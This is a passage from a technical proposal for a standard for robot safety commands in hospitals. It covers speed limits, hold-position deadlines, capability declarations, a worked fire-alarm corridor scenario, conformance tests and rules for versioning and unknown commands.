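In words, after a robot receives a limit, its speed must fall to that limit within *T* seconds and not exceed it until the restriction expires or somebody validly releases it. "Hold position" replaces the speed condition with a requirement that no part of the robot move more than 5 cm from where it stopped.

Suppose three robots receive a limit of 0.25 metres per second, with a deadline of two seconds:

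| Time after receipt | Robot P | Robot Q | Robot R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.25 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 3 s | 0.2 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 4 s | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Result | Passes | Fails, because it speeds up again | Fails, because it is late |

If the formula left out the part with W, robot Q would also pass, and so would a machine that stopped for a twentieth of a second and then drove on, as the Cruise taxi did in San Francisco.

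*Towards Rule-Based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* uses a language designed for non-experts instead of temporal logic. A typical rule in such a language reports a fault if the robot stays above its maximum speed for two seconds. The delay helps prevent false alarms from a noisy sensor, but a robot could exceed the limit for 1.9 seconds, slow down briefly and do it again without triggering a fault. The draft instead averages the measured speed over a tenth of a second, which smooths out the noise and leaves less time for speeding to go undetected. A standard could print the requirement in words for hospital managers and as a formula for test software.

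Programmers can also use a formula like this to check software before it runs. Gwendolen, the planning language that Michaloski and colleagues used, comes with a model checker, which searches every state a program could reach for one that breaks a rule. The number of states grows very quickly with program size. The NASA tool on which the checker is built works best on programs of fewer than 10,000 lines, although engineers have found errors in larger ones. A small controller that only enforces speed limits might be short enough, but a robot's complete navigation software would probably be far too long. The check covers only the software, so engineers still have to test the brakes separately.

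### What each robot declares

Before anyone can rely on these commands, the robot has to declare how well it can carry them out. PackML offers a precedent. The OPC Foundation's *StateMachines Overview* requires every machine to list its available states and the transitions between them, and the list can shrink if the machine restricts what is currently available. A declaration for robots would similarly need a fixed part and a part that changes with the robot's task.

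Two invented robots might declare the following:

| | Linen cart | Patient-lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Versions supported | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Lowest steady speed | 0.1 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Steepest slope | 5% | level floors only |
| Longest time to hold position | 1.6 s on the level, 3.1 s on a 5% slope | 0.6 s, or 9 s while lifting a patient |
| Longest stopping distance | 1.3 m on the level, 2.4 m on a 5% slope | 0.2 m |
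| Safe state | Parked against a wall with its brakes on | Patient seated or lying down, arms still, brakes on |
| Longest time to reach the safe state | 30 s | 9 s |
| If it loses contact | Holds position after 0.5 s | Lowers the patient, then holds position |
| Moving it by hand | A lever at the back releases the brakes | Trained staff only |

A single figure for stopping time would not show how much the slope matters. The cart's brakes can slow it at 1 metre per second squared on a level floor. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity cancels almost half of that, so braking from full speed takes 2.9 seconds instead of 1.5. To stop within two seconds everywhere, the cart would have to stay below about 1 metre per second on the slope.

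The lifting robot's stopping time changes from moment to moment, so the robot should broadcast the current value. A nurse's handset can then show "stops in up to 9 seconds" before she presses anything.

### A fire alarm in the corridor

Both robots are in a level hospital corridor when a smoke detector goes off. The linen cart belongs to a contractor and is driving at full speed. The lifting robot, from another maker, is transferring a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, with its arms moving at 0.1 metres per second.

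The building system sends every robot a command to slow down and then leave the middle of the corridor. A nurse sees a man on crutches falling over between the two robots, but the building system can't detect the fall.

The table follows the messages. F1 and F2 are restrictions from the building system, and N1 is the nurse's. The last two columns give the limit in force on each robot after each step:

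| Time | What happens | Cart | Lifting robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The building system sends F1 to both robots: limit speed to 0.25 m/s within 2 s, for 10 minutes. The network loses the cart's copy. The lifting robot is already slow enough and replies "achieved". | 1.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.3 s | The cart hasn't replied, so the building system sends F1 to both robots again. The cart replies "received" and brakes. | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
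| 1.6 s | The cart replies "achieved". | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 5.0 s | The nurse sends N1 to both robots: hold position within 2 s, until released. The lifting robot replies "late, up to 9 seconds". | 0 | 0, once the patient is in the wheelchair |
| 5.3 s | The cart replies "achieved". | 0 | 0, once the patient is in the wheelchair |
| 13 s | The lifting robot has lowered the patient and replies "achieved". | 0 | 0 |
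| 20 s | The building system sends F2 to both robots: reach safe state within 60 s, until released. The cart replies "blocked by N1". The lifting robot is already in its safe state and replies "achieved". | 0 | 0 |
| 40 s | The man is out of the way. The nurse and the contractor release N1 for the cart, which drives two metres to the wall. | 0.25 m/s, then 0 | 0 |
| 48 s | The cart has parked and replies "achieved". | 0 | 0 |
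| 300 s | The alarm was false, and the building system releases F1 and F2 for both robots. | 1.5 m/s | 0 |

The lost message delayed the cart's response by 0.3 seconds, and the cart travelled 45 cm in that time. The building system detected the loss only because a reply was missing. It could repeat F1 to both robots without checking which one had missed it, because the second copy changed nothing for the lifting robot, which already had the restriction.

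The lifting robot couldn't meet the nurse's deadline without endangering its patient. It replied within a fraction of a second that its arms would keep moving, so she could keep the man clear of them. If it had sent nothing until it stopped, she might have thought her command had failed. F1 stayed in force throughout those eight seconds, so the arms couldn't speed up to meet her deadline.

At 20 seconds, the building system's command to move to the wall conflicts with the nurse's command to stay still. The draft doesn't rank senders, so the stricter command applies. If fire alarms outranked nurses, the cart would have driven off while the man was still on the floor.

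This rule also kept the cart standing in an escape route for 20 seconds after the building system had sent the command to park, which would have been serious if the fire had been real and people had been leaving with beds. Staff who knew about the lever at the back could have pulled it and pushed the cart aside. The building system should also pass the cart's reply to the nurse's handset, because she may not know that her hold is blocking the corridor.

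The last row shows that the building system can release only its own restrictions. The lifting robot still has a patient beside it and stays where it is until the nurse and the robot's operator release N1.

### Conformance tests

An independent laboratory could start from the stopping measurements that makers of industrial arms already take under ISO 10218. However, *Robot stopping distances and times*, part of a manual for ABB robots, gives measurements taken with only one joint moving, and warns that the robot can take longer and travel farther to stop when several joints move together. A bystander needs the larger figure, so the draft requires every part of the robot to move as it normally would during a test.

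The tests for slopes, lost links and conflicting commands are new proposals:

| Test | What the laboratory does | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Sends "hold position" at full speed with no load and with 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum load | It stops within the declared time and distance and doesn't drop or shift the load |
| Slope | Repeats the full-load test down the steepest declared slope, on a dry floor and a wet one, then leaves the robot standing for ten minutes | It also doesn't roll or slide |
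| Awkward moments | Sends "hold position" at many different points in a turn, a stride or a lift | It stays upright, and replies "late" if it needs more time |
| Lost link | Switches off the transmitter, blocks the antenna and restarts the receiver while the robot is moving | It does what its declaration specifies each time, and a restored link doesn't lift any restriction |
| Repeated and reordered messages | Sends five messages in every possible order, with random repeats | The same restrictions are active at the end of every run |
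| Conflicting commands | Has two senders set different limits, then has one of them release its own | It always keeps to the lowest limit still active |
| Faulty messages | Sends damaged, incomplete and forged messages | None of them makes it move faster |
| Unnecessary stops | Runs the robot on an ordinary route for a week without sending any restrictions | It stops no more often than its maker has declared |

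Five messages can arrive in 120 different orders, and a computer can test them all quickly while the robot stands on blocks. Braking tests take longer, so a laboratory will be tempted to do only a few. Three runs without a failure, the number that ISO asks for with mine vehicles, would be weak evidence, because a robot that failed half the time would still have one chance in eight of passing all three. As a rough guide, if a robot passes *n* runs without failing, the laboratory can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Thirty such runs therefore support a claim of less than 10%, and 300 runs less than 1%. Both limits are far above the failure rates that engineers calculate for a rated safety function, so such tests can only supplement a proper assessment of the design.

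Other people also need to be able to check the results. *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a way to do this. It describes a small device, which is still being built, that sits between a robot's controller and its motors and enforces simple caps on speed, acceleration, force and position. A machine-readable "safety contract" would set out the units, the operating modes, how the robot stops and what evidence a test must record. A shared set of tests would include malformed messages and attempts to make the device hang. Each test would produce an "evidence pack" containing the exact configuration, software build, outcomes and response times, which another laboratory could use to repeat it.

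The contract is close to a capability declaration with the test requirements attached. But the evidence pack records response times as percentiles, up to P99, the time that 99% of responses stay within. If a hospital's robots receive 1,000 stop commands a year, about ten responses may be slower than that, possibly by a lot. The draft would therefore also require reporting the slowest response time and the number of failed runs.

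The proposal includes no test results, and its author questions whether enforcing limits at the motors matters much compared with the risks from poor perception or planning. Those limits would not have helped, for instance, if the nurse had failed to notice the man on the floor. The author also worries that needless stops may encourage people to bypass the device, so the draft includes a test for needless stops.

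### New versions and unknown commands

Hospitals will keep robots for years, so new handsets will have to work with old robots. VDA uses a common three-part scheme to number versions of its warehouse interface. The first number changes when a new version may not work with older software, for instance because it adds a compulsory field. The second changes when a version adds optional features, and the third when it corrects small errors. The suggested address of each message includes the first number, so a robot that subscribes to version 3 wouldn't receive a message published only for version 4. Warehouse engineers can resolve this mismatch when they set up the robots and the fleet control together, but in a hospital corridor it would prevent a nurse's new handset from stopping an old cart.

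Different editions of PackML are in use at the same time, as are those of ISO 10218. The OPC Foundation's model follows the 2015 edition, while Schneider Electric's *PackML Base State Model* follows the 2022 edition.

In the draft, later versions may add commands but may never change the first four. The names and meanings of the command, limit, deadline and identifier fields are also permanent. If a command turns out to be badly defined, the standard withdraws it and gives the replacement a new name, so an old robot can't confuse the two.

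The draft requires each new command to include one of the three original restrictions as a fallback, for robots that don't recognise the command. A robot that ignored unknown commands might drive into a danger that somebody had tried to warn it about. If robots stopped for unknown commands instead, every new feature would halt the older ones. Suppose version 1.1 adds "leave the area" for fire crews, with "limit speed to 0.25 m/s" as the fallback. An old cart would slow down and reply that it had carried out only the fallback, so the crew would know that they had to move it themselves.

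New fields in an existing command need a different rule, because older robots will ignore them. Suppose a later version lets the sender of "hold position" exempt a robot's arms, so that the robot can finish handing over a tray. An older robot would hold its arms still too. This is inconvenient but stricter than the sender asked for, so the draft allows the new field. A field that made the command stricter, such as one that also switched off a cleaning robot's ultraviolet lamp, would be dangerous to ignore, so the change would need a new command with a fallback.

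The rule is reversed for a release. A robot must refuse any release that contains a field it doesn't recognise, and wait for one that it can carry out completely. For example, a later version might let a nurse release a robot on condition that it stays below 0.5 metres per second. An old robot that ignored the condition would drive off at full speed.
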